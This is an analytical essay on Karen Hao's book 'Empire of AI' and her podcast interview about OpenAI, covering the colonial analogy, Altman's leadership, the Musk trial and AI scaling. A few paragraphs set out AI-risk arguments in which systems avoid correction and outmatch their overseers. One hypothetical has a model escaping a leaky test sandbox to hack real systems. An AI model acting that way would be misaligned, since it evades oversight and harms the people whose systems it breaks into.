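# Karen Hao on Tech Won't Save Us: "Empire of AI" and OpenAI (2025)

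## Who is speaking, and what does Hao mean by an AI "empire"?

Karen Hao is a journalist who has covered artificial intelligence for MIT Technology Review, The Wall Street Journal and The Atlantic. Her book *Empire of AI*, published in May 2025, is both a history of OpenAI and an argument about power. It won the National Book Critics Circle Award for Nonfiction. On 12 June 2025 she discussed it for 51 minutes with the tech critic Paris Marx in *We All Suffer from OpenAI's Pursuit of Scale*, episode 280 of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us. Marx makes the show in partnership with The Nation, a progressive American magazine, and re-aired the conversation on 8 January 2026 with a new introduction.

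OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Sam Altman, now its chief executive, founded it with Elon Musk and others in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, and it later added a for-profit arm.

OpenAI's stated aim is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Hao takes the definition literally, as a plan to automate people's jobs. She also thinks the idea lacks a sound basis, because scientists don't agree on what human intelligence is and so have no agreed way to tell when a machine has matched it. On The Intercept's podcast in January 2026, she added that the meaning of AGI changes with the audience, from a wonderful digital assistant for consumers to a cure for cancer when Altman addresses Congress.

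OpenAI has pursued AGI by scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power. A model is a neural network, a program that works out statistical patterns in a mass of text or images and uses them to produce more. Training on more data takes more arithmetic, and so more chips. In Democracy Now!'s *Karen Hao on How AI Colonialism Is Threatening the World* (2025), Hao said that researchers once trained a model on a single chip, or a dozen at a rich university, and that Google used perhaps a couple of hundred, while one model now takes hundreds of thousands. Those chips sit in data centres that need land, electricity and often drinking water. The talk of empire starts here, because a decision to train software this way is also a claim on other people's resources.

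Marx doesn't pretend to be a neutral interviewer. On the episode page, Tech Won't Save Us asks listeners for money because venture capitalists won't fund critical analysis of the industry. Marx calls the book "stunning" on air, and in the introduction to the replay ranks it among the best of 2025. The questions mostly extend Hao's case, so the interview presents her view clearly but does little to test it. At one point Marx suggests that for all its harms the technology "isn't even going to deliver", and Hao replies "Exactly".

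### How Hao came to the argument

Hao studied mechanical engineering at MIT and worked at a San Francisco start-up. She explained in Analyse Asia's *The AI Industry Is Building Modern Empires with Karen Hao* that she left because Silicon Valley seemed to reward profitable technology over technology in the public interest. She switched to journalism, and her first employer happened to assign her to AI.

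OpenAI caught Hao's attention as a laboratory that claimed to have no commercial aims. By 2019 that claim looked doubtful. OpenAI had started to withhold research after promising to publish everything, Musk had left, the company had created a for-profit arm, and Altman had become chief executive. Just after it agreed to let her in, it announced a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. She spent three days there that year and says she went in prepared to believe the premise.

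Her 2020 profile in MIT Technology Review compared how OpenAI described itself with what she had seen. The company claimed to be transparent and collaborative, but it was highly secretive, and executives repeatedly told her that it had to be number one in AI progress to fulfil its mission, which makes everyone else a rival. OpenAI then refused to talk to her for three years.

The same profile later helped Hao get interviews. She told Democracy Now! that many employees had liked it and wanted to talk to her because they thought she would get the story right. She interviewed roughly 260 people, more than 90 of them current or former OpenAI people, though not Altman. People who come forward because they admired a critical article are not a random sample of a workforce. Still, she had enough witnesses to compare what several of them had heard in the same period, and she built her picture of Altman's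 conduct that way.

Hao's idea of an AI empire is older than her OpenAI book. In *Decolonizing the Future* (Hendrix, 2025), she traces it to reporting she began in 2019, when she kept coming across companies from rich countries that went to poor ones for cheap labour or loosely protected data. In South Africa, for example, facial-recognition firms were collecting data on Black people's faces while critics were attacking their products for errors on dark skin. The reporting became "AI Colonialism", a 2022 series for MIT Technology Review.

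She was drafting a book proposal on that theme when ChatGPT came out. Her agent asked what it changed, and she said it massively accelerated everything she had been describing. The agent told her to tell the story through OpenAI, and by early 2023 she had the plan for this book. She therefore had her thesis before she chose OpenAI as its main example. There is nothing wrong with working that way, but it matters when judging how well OpenAI fits the thesis.

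### The argument, part by part

The book draws four parallels between AI companies and the old colonial powers, and Hao went through them in order on The Intercept. She doesn't list them in her interview with Marx, but most of the material comes up at different points in the hour.

Empires grew rich on resources that belonged to others, and Hao argues that AI companies do the same with the work of artists and writers, personal data that people posted for other reasons, and the land, energy and water that data centres consume. She tells Marx that chips, data and water are limited, so a company that can "squat on those resources" gains an edge over its rivals, provided it can also convince everyone that AI has no other way forward. The most interesting idea in the interview is that, if she is right, large companies have a reason to want enormous models whether or not the science requires them.

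Empires also depended on labour they paid badly or not at all. Hao tells Marx about Kenyan contractors who sorted abusive text for OpenAI, and on The Intercept she discusses them alongside Venezuelans who label training data during their country's economic crisis. Speaking to the Turkish news site Bianet, she extends the labour comparison to people whose jobs the finished systems threaten.

Her claims about control of knowledge vary the most between interviews. She tells Marx that the companies have "monopolies on AI talent" and that few independent researchers remain, so the field studies what suits its funders and other approaches wither. On Analyse Asia she compared this to a world in which the fossil fuel industry funded most climate scientists. On The Intercept she went further and said that the industry actively censors any research that reveals inconvenient truths. That is a different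 accusation, because a company that hires most of a field will tilt its agenda even if it suppresses no results. She gave no example of censorship on The Intercept, and she gives Marx no figure for the share of researchers funded by companies.

Hao's last parallel is how empires justify themselves. Colonial powers claimed to bring civilisation, and each claimed to be better than its rivals, as the British did of the Dutch and the French of the British. Hao says AI companies similarly argue that the good empire must win or an evil one will. For OpenAI the evil empire was at first Google, and Silicon Valley now mostly names China. Hao makes this argument in the book and in other interviews. With Marx, she describes OpenAI's mission as a recruiting tool and belief in AGI as "quasi-religious", but she leaves out the rivalry, which changed her theory. She told Hendrix that she had first applied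 the word empire to the AI industry as a whole. In the book she treats each company as its own empire, because the old empires used competition with bad empires to excuse what they did.

Hao also tells Marx that Altman has used the word himself. When he left Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator he ran before OpenAI, he said he was proud of having built an empire. The remark shows his taste for growth but is weak evidence for anything else, because business people call all sorts of things empires and he was talking about a different organisation.

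In a passage that Democracy Now! read on air, Hao acknowledges that the companies have not engaged in the "overt violence and brutality" of colonial history. She also said on The Intercept that the new empires move much faster than the British Empire did, at the pace of bits rather than ships.

### Does the comparison hold?

Hao tells Marx that she expected to lose readers over the empire argument, and that some people have told her they reject her politics but love the reporting. Reviewers were similarly divided. Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor writing in The New York Times, called the book a corrective to tech journalism that rarely leaves Silicon Valley. *The True Threat of OpenAI* (Deck, 2025), published in The Nation, the podcast's partner, called the imperial claim "compellingly argued" but said it is often in the background while the book returns to office intrigue. Science News'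 *Does the AI industry operate like a modern colonial empire?* accepted the comparison but found her roadmap for change "a little rudimentary".

Tibor Dessewffy, who is more doubtful, finds in *Too early to tell* that the history of OpenAI is the most persuasive part of the book and that the empire analogy is underdeveloped. Hao draws only one specific historical parallel, to the East India Company, and only sketches it. Dessewffy also argues that AI companies exploited existing inequality and sometimes made it worse, but did not create it. Data work can be a means of survival for a Venezuelan living through hyperinflation, and Dessewffy thinks "exploitation" alone doesn't describe that.

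Quinn Slobodian, a historian at Boston University, admires Hao's book but wants to stop using the word "empire" for AI companies. In *Digital Bandung*, published in The Ideas Letter, he writes that historians use the word for an expanding state that rules diverse peoples through hierarchy. Transnational corporations already spanned borders and made governments nervous, he argues, and calling such companies empires adds outrage but not much understanding. He thinks the usual picture of the old empires is also wrong, because they ruled cheaply through local middlemen and traded as well as took. He adds that today's users enjoy the technology, and that more than half of Americans own part of the big tech companies through shares or pensions. The point about ownership is fair about Americans, but it doesn't help a contractor in Nairobi.

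By 2026 the vocabulary had spread well beyond tech criticism. Pope Leo XIV warned that AI risked becoming a new form of colonialism, and Michigan Public (2026) linked the warning to Hao's critique. Couldry and Mejias (2026), communications scholars who have worked on "data colonialism" for almost a decade, take up the definition of colonialism in *AI's Colonial Reckoning*, their reply to Slobodian. They agree with him that capitalism still orders the world, and they reduce colonialism to a drive to seize vast assets across the globe for an elite and a mindset that excuses the seizure. If colonialism means only that, Hao's case is easy to make, but plenty of oil and mining companies would qualify too.

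To the charge that she is describing ordinary capitalism, Hao replied more specifically on The Intercept that colonialism fuses capital with ideology. She told Analyse Asia that the AI companies' business logic doesn't fully add up. In her view, profit alone can't explain what they spend, and belief in AGI explains the rest. If she is right, this mission separates an AI empire from any other multinational, though Marx's listeners hear less about it than about the rest of her argument. Her claim is also hard to check, because investors have backed many unproven technologies without such an ideology, and Dessewffy notes that optimism about AGI may come from watching the systems improve.

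A simpler objection, which neither Hao nor Marx raises in the interview, is that a country hosting a data centre has made a trade. It offers land, power and water in the hope of investment and jobs, and no military force is involved.

Slobodian's history helps Hao's argument. If colonial powers traded on lopsided terms, then a relationship can be colonial even when it involves a contract. Hao's example of the East India Company follows this pattern. She told Hendrix that the company began with generally mutual business, gained economic and then political leverage in India, and finally could do as it liked while others bore the consequences. She fears what the stronger party can do once the deal has made it indispensable.

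She came closest to a direct answer in a February 2026 interview with the AI Now Institute (2026), a research group critical of the industry. She said poorer countries want a say in AI but lack capital, so they offer their people, minerals and data, having little else to offer because colonialism stripped them of the growth that rich countries enjoyed. She sympathises with governments in that position. Her account explains why the bargain is lopsided, but it doesn't show that a government would do better by refusing it. As an alternative, she wants small systems built by and for the people who use them, like the speech-recognition tool that Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand, trained on a couple of hundred hours of donated audio. By August 2026 she was firmer, telling Ajeet Mahale in *How the imperial myth of AI's inevitability fuels resource extraction* that decolonial AI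 has to be local. Such tools are valuable, but they only partly solve the problem because they don't give a finance minister the foreign investment he or she wants.

Hao's argument is stronger when it draws on the terms of actual deals. Nicol Turner Lee of Brookings warns that data centres bring rural American communities few permanent jobs and uncertain local benefits. Hao told Democracy Now! that Meta came into New Mexico under the name Greater Kudu LLC, and that residents learned the company was Meta only after the deal had closed. People can't bargain well with a company they can't identify. But these communities are in the United States, which suggests that the broader problem is weak bargaining power, and that colonial history is one of several causes.

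Her best-known case supports the same conclusion. Chilean activists fought a Google data centre near Santiago. Hao overstated the project's water use in the book and later corrected it. By her account, the activists were open to a deal but would not give up their fresh water without a mutually beneficial agreement. Dessewffy relates from the book that they canvassed neighbours and pressed local politicians until the plan was dead. Colonial subjects could seldom refuse in this way, so the episode looks more like a very large company bargaining with much weaker people than like imperial rule.

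## How does Hao explain OpenAI's changes of course and Sam Altman's influence?

On Tech Won't Save Us, Hao attributes OpenAI's turn away from its founding promises to Altman's skill at spotting what is currently holding the organisation back, which she calls the bottleneck, and finding a way past it. Once the bottleneck changes, OpenAI can drop whatever solved the last one.

At first OpenAI lacked talent. Google employed most of the leading AI researchers and OpenAI couldn't match its salaries, so OpenAI offered them a higher purpose. Altman asked Ilya Sutskever, then at Google, if he wanted to do more than build products for a for-profit company. Sutskever became chief scientist, and other researchers came to learn from him. About a year and a half in, the executives decided that being number one meant scaling up existing techniques with bigger supercomputers than anyone had used, which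 required capital they didn't have. They created the for-profit arm in 2019 to raise it, and Microsoft then invested $1 billion. By then, in Hao's telling, OpenAI no longer needed openness and a purely nonprofit structure to attract researchers, so it could easily drop them.

### What the founders wrote at the time

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its charitable purpose, and the case made many early emails public. Hao drew on documents from the lawsuit, so they are not a wholly independent check on her account. The private notes of Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder and now its president, are a better check because extracts appeared in a court filing in January 2026, after her book was published.

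The emails that OpenAI (2024) published in its defence fit Hao's dates well. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that AI still lacked key ideas, that top people produce them, and that massive computing clusters "play a less important role". By June 2017 he wrote that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. A month later he wanted to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and he called funding the biggest piece outside the founders' direct control. But he also wrote that they were "now bottlenecked by number of smart people trying out ideas". Talent was still scarce when capital became scarce too, so the two stages were less distinct than in Hao's account.

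OpenAI says it learned through its research how much money it needed. While building a system to play the video game Dota, it found that it needed far more computing power than it had imagined, and then that AGI would take billions of dollars. It also says Musk himself wanted a for-profit. He had suggested an ordinary corporation with a parallel nonprofit in November 2015, and in September 2017 he had a public benefit corporation registered as OpenAI's new form. He asked for a majority stake and initial control, and the others refused. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) adds notes of a call that month in which Musk wants to move away from the nonprofit form but "not lose moral high ground". Musk left OpenAI in February 2018.

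This is a better answer to Musk than to Hao, who doesn't deny that OpenAI needed money. Her claim is about what the mission was for, and an email Brockman sent Musk in January 2018 strongly supports it. Brockman wrote that "our biggest tool is the moral high ground", and that to keep it they must try their best to remain a nonprofit and "be perceived as" a place that provides a public good to researchers. In the same list, though, he wrote that their duty should be to humanity and that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". People can believe in a mission and also know that it helps them recruit. The emails show that the founders used the mission, but not that it was only a lure.

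The documents fit less well with the credit, or blame, that Hao gives Altman for the strategy. In 2017 the push for a for-profit came mostly from Brockman, Sutskever and Musk. Brockman told Musk in July that OpenAI should become a for-profit at the start of 2018. In November, according to Brockman's notes, Altman said that his views were weakly held and that, if the other two wouldn't be happy in a nonprofit, "let's figure out the b-corp", meaning a company with a stated public purpose. When Musk broke off the talks in September, Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. But if Hao is right about Altman, what he wrote to Musk is weak evidence of what he thought.

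Brockman's notes also suggest a financial motive, which the bottleneck account leaves out. Roytburg (2026), in *Musk vs. Altman*, reports that he wrote in September 2017, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Brockman later testified that his stake was worth about $30 billion.

The best-known passage comes from November 2017. Brockman wrote that they could not tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they formed a company three months later "then it was a lie". Musk's side treated this as an admission of deceit. OpenAI says it shows the founders declining to make a promise they might break. The longer text supports OpenAI's reading, but another line is less favorable to the company. In it, Brockman imagines turning OpenAI into a for-profit and writes that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him". Roytburg reports that Brockman and Altman had assured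 Musk at a meeting that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. The company says nobody ever told Musk that they had accepted his terms.

### What Altman told different people

Some people who knew Altman told Hao he was the Steve Jobs of their generation, while others called him a manipulative liar. She noticed that their opinion depended on whether they shared his goals. So she stopped asking whether he was honest and instead asked each person what he had told them, in a particular meeting at a particular time, about what he believed and why the company was acting as it was. Comparing their answers, she concluded that he was telling different people different things.

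Hao gives the example of two factions that believe AGI is possible. The boomers, whom others call accelerationists, think it will bring utopia. The doomers, many of whom work on AI safety, think it could destroy humanity. When Hao asked members of each faction whether Altman was one of their own, both groups said yes.

Her method was good, because someone's memory of a statement is easier to check than their opinion of the speaker's character. But the example proves less than it seems to. A person can consistently think that AGI will probably be wonderful and that it might kill everyone, and each faction may have heard only the part it liked. Showing deception requires contradictory statements, and the question about particular meetings is the one that could reveal them.

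A letter among the emails from OpenAI supports her more directly. On 20 September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman told Altman that they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgements during the talks with Musk. They wrote that his stated reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed, and asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They also praised him for standing up to Musk. They wrote this two years before Hao first visited the company, so neither her questions nor the later fight over Altman can have influenced it.

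### The board crisis and the trial

OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, and he was back within five days. Hao tells Marx that this happened both because boomers and doomers were clashing inside the company and because Altman left many people uneasy about where he stood and whether he was leading them where he said. She adds that Silicon Valley has many storytellers with a loose relationship to the truth, but that this trait became more dangerous at OpenAI because both factions thought the fate of humanity was at stake.

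Hao says the board made a lot of missteps and was not open about what it had done or why, though she allows that it was constrained. Altman knew how to feed titbits to reporters, and she thinks this helped create the public impression that the board had wronged him. She tells Marx that, whoever was right, "just a handful of people" were making enormously consequential decisions, and she would rather question that than argue about whether Altman should have stayed.

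Musk's lawsuit came to trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026, and several people at the centre of the crisis testified. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, said in recorded testimony that her concern was Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", which is almost exactly what Hao had reported. But Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) also reports her saying that she wanted him to remain chief executive because the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

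Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 in which he said Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying" and pitted executives against one another. He later signed a letter calling for Altman's return, and testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. Helen Toner, a former director, cited a pattern of behaviour related to Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". Tasha McCauley, who lost her board seat with Toner when Altman returned, also testified about the decision to fire him. Altman disputed these accounts, saying "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson", as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*.

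This testimony strongly supports Hao's second cause but supports her first much less. Murati, Sutskever and Toner complained about problems with candour, management and oversight, which a board can object to whatever its members think about AGI. Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the board had voiced "extreme concern" that the company released ChatGPT without telling it. That concern may have been partly about safety, but any board would object to not being told. Zilis is the mother of four of Musk's children and works for one of his companies.

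It is hard to say how independent this evidence is of Hao's reporting, since the OpenAI people she interviewed for the book may include some of the witnesses or colleagues who had heard their stories. The witnesses also aren't fully independent of each other, since Toner testified that Sutskever's concerns were a starting point for the board's decision. The trial added oaths, cross-examination and a memo from the time, but not a new set of observers. Murati had also founded her own AI company by the time of the trial, but she and Sutskever are more believable because both had wanted Altman back, so neither was simply his enemy.

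The verdict did not settle any of this, because the nine jurors found on 18 May 2026, after two hours, that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding as the court's own. Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely, and also threw out the claim that Microsoft had aided the breach. OpenAI had argued that any harm to Musk came before the cut-off dates for the three counts, which The American Bazaar lists as 5 August 2021, 5 August 2022 and 14 November 2021.

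The verdict form reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) shows that the jurors answered only questions about time limits. The court therefore did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI's leaders broke it, or whether Altman and Brockman unjustly enriched themselves, and it made no finding on Altman's honesty. Musk said the next day that he would appeal. He might have struggled on the merits too. The law professor Sam Brunson told Roytburg before the trial that donors generally can't sue a charity for changing course, and that a nonprofit may own a profitable subsidiary.

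### Who controls OpenAI now

OpenAI adopted its present structure on 28 October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which must advance its stated mission and consider the interests of everyone it affects as well as its shareholders. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the Foundation's stake at that point as 26%, Microsoft's as about 27%, and that of employees and other investors as the remaining 47%. The Foundation's stake has since fallen to roughly 22.5%, but its control doesn't depend on the size of that stake, because it alone appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time.

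The nonprofit is still formally in charge, but when the new structure took effect, seven of the eight members of the Foundation's board, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and OpenAI promised that within a year a second director would no longer serve on both boards. Because the overlap means the board mostly supervises itself, it is a weak check, and Hao's complaint about a handful of people still applies.

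Altman told the court that OpenAI had created an "extremely large charity", and by assets he is right. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) describes a tax filing, obtained by The New York Times, that valued the Foundation's stake at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. The Foundation awarded about $41 million in grants that year, though it had started the year with about $14 million on hand and received its shares only in October. So far, almost all of its wealth is its stake in the company it is meant to oversee.

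OpenAI still needs capital, and it filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 (Wheatley, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*, 2026). At the same time, Altman published a post arguing that a handful of companies or governments should not control AI (Business Today, *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power*, 2026). Hao would probably agree with that argument but doubt that OpenAI is the right company to act on it.

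OpenAI then delayed its listing. In June, Dina reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (2026) that Altman was holding out for a trillion-dollar valuation. In September Altman ruled out 2026 and cited the work needed on safety and alignment, according to Ma's *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (2026). These explanations could both be true, and the first came from a press report, so they are not clear evidence of another case of different stories for different audiences. By December OpenAI was planning to list in the first half of 2027. It had also cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion after weak demand, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

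### Are the boomers and doomers religious?

Hao calls both factions "quasi-religious". The description has some merit, since both expect a transforming event and some people in each have arranged their careers around it. In a July 2017 email, Sutskever predicted that within three years robotics would be completely solved, AI would prove a long-standing theorem and there would be convincing chatbots. Robotics still isn't solved, and the chatbots and theorems arrived years after his deadline. His forecasts were overconfident, but they could be tested and some proved wrong, which makes them unlike most articles of faith.

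Her account of the doomers contains a more serious mistake. She tells Marx that they believe AI "can develop consciousness, go rogue, and ultimately could destroy humanity". Some of them may think machines will be conscious, but the main arguments for catastrophic risk don't depend on that. They start from the fact that developers train systems to achieve goals but can't yet reliably check which goals a system has learned. A system that plans well will be better able to achieve almost any goal if it keeps running, gains resources and avoids correction. If it also outmatches the people trying to stop it, they may lose control of it.

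Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who takes the danger seriously, makes the point with a thought experiment in *Human Compatible* (2019). Suppose you inspect a program and find that it will carry out a plan that destroys humanity. Learning that the program will also be conscious wouldn't change your prediction. Hao's summary of Geoffrey Hinton's worry, that no inferior species has ever controlled a superior one, is also about ability.

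In a smaller hypothetical case of the same kind, a company tests a model's hacking skills in a simulation that is meant to be sealed, but someone has left the test machine connected to the internet. A model trained to finish its task by any means could break into real systems, whether or not it was conscious. Hao could reasonably reply that a system built for one limited purpose would be easier to contain.

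Accelerationists don't recognise themselves in Hao's description either. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and one of the best-known accelerationists, argues in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that AI is code that people own and control, and he bases his optimism on what intelligence has already done for human welfare. He agrees with Hao about the doomers, calling the AI-risk movement a cult, but comparing a group to a religion evidently doesn't settle whether it is wrong.

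Her criticism works better as a point about power. In their September 2017 letter, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that OpenAI's goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship", and they were serious enough about this to refuse him control. But the founders were negotiating over which of them would run the company that built AGI. Musk proposed a board of twelve, or probably sixteen "if this board really ends up deciding the fate of the world".

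## Was Hao right that building ever larger models had stopped paying off?

On Tech Won't Save Us, Hao makes two claims about scaling: that it suits rich companies, because few others can afford the data and chips, and that by June 2025 it had stopped working. Marx doesn't separate the two, but they need different evidence. They are also in tension, because if making models bigger had stopped improving them, poorer rivals should soon have caught up.

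### How scaling won

Hao begins her history with the term "artificial intelligence", which John McCarthy, an assistant professor at Dartmouth College, coined for a 1956 summer study. He had previously called the work automata studies, and decades later he said he chose the new name because he needed money. Hao thinks the name tied the field to recreating human intelligence, so arguments about the mind became arguments about what to build.

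The symbolists believed that intelligence comes from knowledge and encoded facts and rules in ever larger databases, while the connectionists believed that it comes from learning, as when a baby explores the world, and built software that learns from data. To recognise a cat, a symbolist tries to write down what makes something a cat, whereas a connectionist shows a neural network thousands of labelled photographs, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the network until its answers match the labels. Symbolists dominated until the internet made data easy to get, computers got faster, and companies became interested.

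This is a reasonable outline, though a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, AAAI (2025), calls the history of two camps "a cartoon view". That history leaves out researchers who think intelligence needs a body. The symbolic tradition also never died out, and engineers still use its methods to verify computer hardware.

Geoffrey Hinton did much of the work behind deep learning, which is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. Hao respects him but points out his premise that human intelligence is computable. If it is, enough data and computing power should eventually reproduce it. She says many people who expect AGI soon rely on this belief about humans rather than on what software can do. Some probably do, but people can also expect a larger model to be better, without any theory of the mind, because the last few increases in size brought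 improvements.

Hinton's idea also happened to suit large internet companies. They had spent years recording what people did online to target advertising, a business model Shoshana Zuboff calls surveillance capitalism, and had built the hardware to process the data. Deep learning needs both, and it kept poorer rivals out, so in Hao's view the companies naturally took to it.

That explains why companies embraced deep learning but not why it worked. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto, including Sutskever, won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a network trained on two gaming graphics cards. Companies invested heavily in the method only after it had beaten its rivals, and Google bought the team's start-up the following year.

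Hao attributes OpenAI's pursuit of scale to three people. Sutskever shared Hinton's premise and held the then extreme view that existing techniques only needed to be pushed to their limits. Altman had spent his career helping start-ups add zeros to their user numbers and funding rounds, and Brockman was just as keen to scale. They decided to get the largest supercomputer they could, which Microsoft built, and "see what happens". The result was dramatically more fluent language, which they thought they could sell.

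### The evidence Hao had in June 2025

Hao tells Marx that OpenAI has "run out of their scaling rope" and that Anthropic, Google and Meta have noticed this too. She says the models had become more fluent but still broke down in languages other than English and in tasks like mathematics and physics, where companies only "pretended" to be making huge gains. The one source she names is a New York Times article by Cade Metz, which she says cited a survey of "longtime AI researchers" in which 75% thought we still lack the techniques for AGI.

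The survey is AAAI's. Slashdot's *Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Any Time Soon* quotes at length from the article, which names the association and gives the result as "more than three-quarters". Respondents rated the chance that scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI, and 76% called it unlikely or very unlikely, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Hao made a small change by turning this judgement about odds into a flat statement that the techniques are missing. "Longtime" is also a stretch, since about a fifth of the 475 respondents were students.

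The bigger problem is that the question was about AGI, not the next model. Someone can think that scaling will never produce AGI and still expect next year's model to be much better at algebra. So the survey doesn't show that gains were fading. In fact, the article Hao cites reports that benchmark tests in mathematics and programming showed the technology improving at a consistent rate.

Some 67% of the survey's respondents were mainly academics and 19% worked in corporate research, so most had no inside knowledge of the newest models, though they also had less financial reason to praise them. AAAI let respondents choose their topics, and only 55% answered the questions on reasoning, so the 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people. By Hao's own account, most researchers also thought AI needed new techniques before OpenAI tried scaling, so the survey is some evidence against scaling,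 but weaker than if researchers had not doubted it before.

Hao's view had expert support, however. In Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, Stuart Russell said that since shortly after GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023, "the gains from scaling have been incremental and expensive". Russell worries about catastrophic risk from AI, so this view wasn't limited to people who thought the technology was hype.

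### What the models did next

Her claim about mathematics looked wrong within six weeks of the interview, when experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

Scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that the research group Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians, show progress over a longer period. The best models solved under 2% when Epoch released it in November 2024. Benjamin Todd, a writer who was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, predicted 32% by the end of 2026. Todd reported in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that models reached 94% by September.

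That same month OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's computer-checked proof shows that they can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, and Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit. He says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute hardly affects Hao's claim, because Buckmaster was using AI too. In November he and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force.

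The equations come from physics, but the result is mathematical, so it applies to only half of what she said. It also doesn't cover languages other than English.

Whether these results refute her claim about scaling depends on how the companies got them. In June 2025 they had three main ways to use computing power to make models more capable.

Hao is describing pretraining, in which a model reads an enormous quantity of text and learns to predict the next word. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by OpenAI researchers, found that prediction error fell roughly in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the computing power used in training. Ten times the computing power cuts the error by about 11%, and halving the error takes about a million times as much. The companies expected diminishing returns from the start, but were betting that small drops in error would bring useful new abilities.

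Reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model. The model attempts many problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. A company can also use more computing power when the model answers a question, by letting it reason for longer or try the same problem many times.

The Chinese company DeepSeek separated these effects in an experiment it published in January 2025. It applied only reinforcement learning to a pretrained model, without making the model larger, and the score on an American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. When the model answered each question many times and the researchers took the most common answer, the score reached 86.7%.

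OpenAI's figures from the following month also show that a larger model still helped, but that reinforcement learning helped far more. GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, scored about 37% on the same competition, up from 9% for the older GPT-4o. But o3-mini, a small model that OpenAI had trained to reason using reinforcement learning, scored 87%.

If Hao meant only that larger pretraining was giving less for the money, she had a point. But she was wrong about AI progress as a whole, because the companies had already found other ways to improve their models, and the results were public five months before she spoke to Marx. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the gains of 2026 came from larger pretraining, because companies don't publish how they divide their computing power. The methods also depend on each other, since reinforcement learning has nothing to strengthen unless the pretrained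 model sometimes gets the answer right.

AI still required a lot of computing power. If all 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes for the full 88 hours, they used about a century of agent time on one problem. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the company's earlier trend, which the company attributed partly to more computing power. This weakens Hao's claim that scale had stopped working, but it supports her argument about resources, because companies have a reason to keep adding chips if doing so improves their models.

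Researchers who favored symbolic AI also deserve some credit. Neural networks searched for the Navier–Stokes proof, but the software that checks such a proof follows explicit logical rules. In AAAI's survey, about 62% of respondents thought that at least half of the techniques in a system with human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. That estimate looks too high now, but combining neural networks with symbolic methods has worked.

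### Can anyone else play?

Open-weight models offer a test of Hao's other claim. Their makers publish the numbers a model learns in training, called weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run and adapt the model. If scale shut everyone else out, these models should be far behind.

Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale in early December. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. A university or a small company can therefore use something close to the state of the art. The leading companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, so the real gap is larger.

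But Hao is right that only rich organisations can train models at the frontier, even if others can use them. Amazon is one of the richest companies in the world, and Kimi's developer, Moonshot, is a well-funded laboratory that trains on advanced chips. AAAI says the scale and cost of the leading models keep academics from developing them, and asks whether partnerships with industry would create too large a conflict of interest. Hao's picture of a few companies controlling access fits less well, because some of the organisations that can train these models give them away.

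### Profit and advertising

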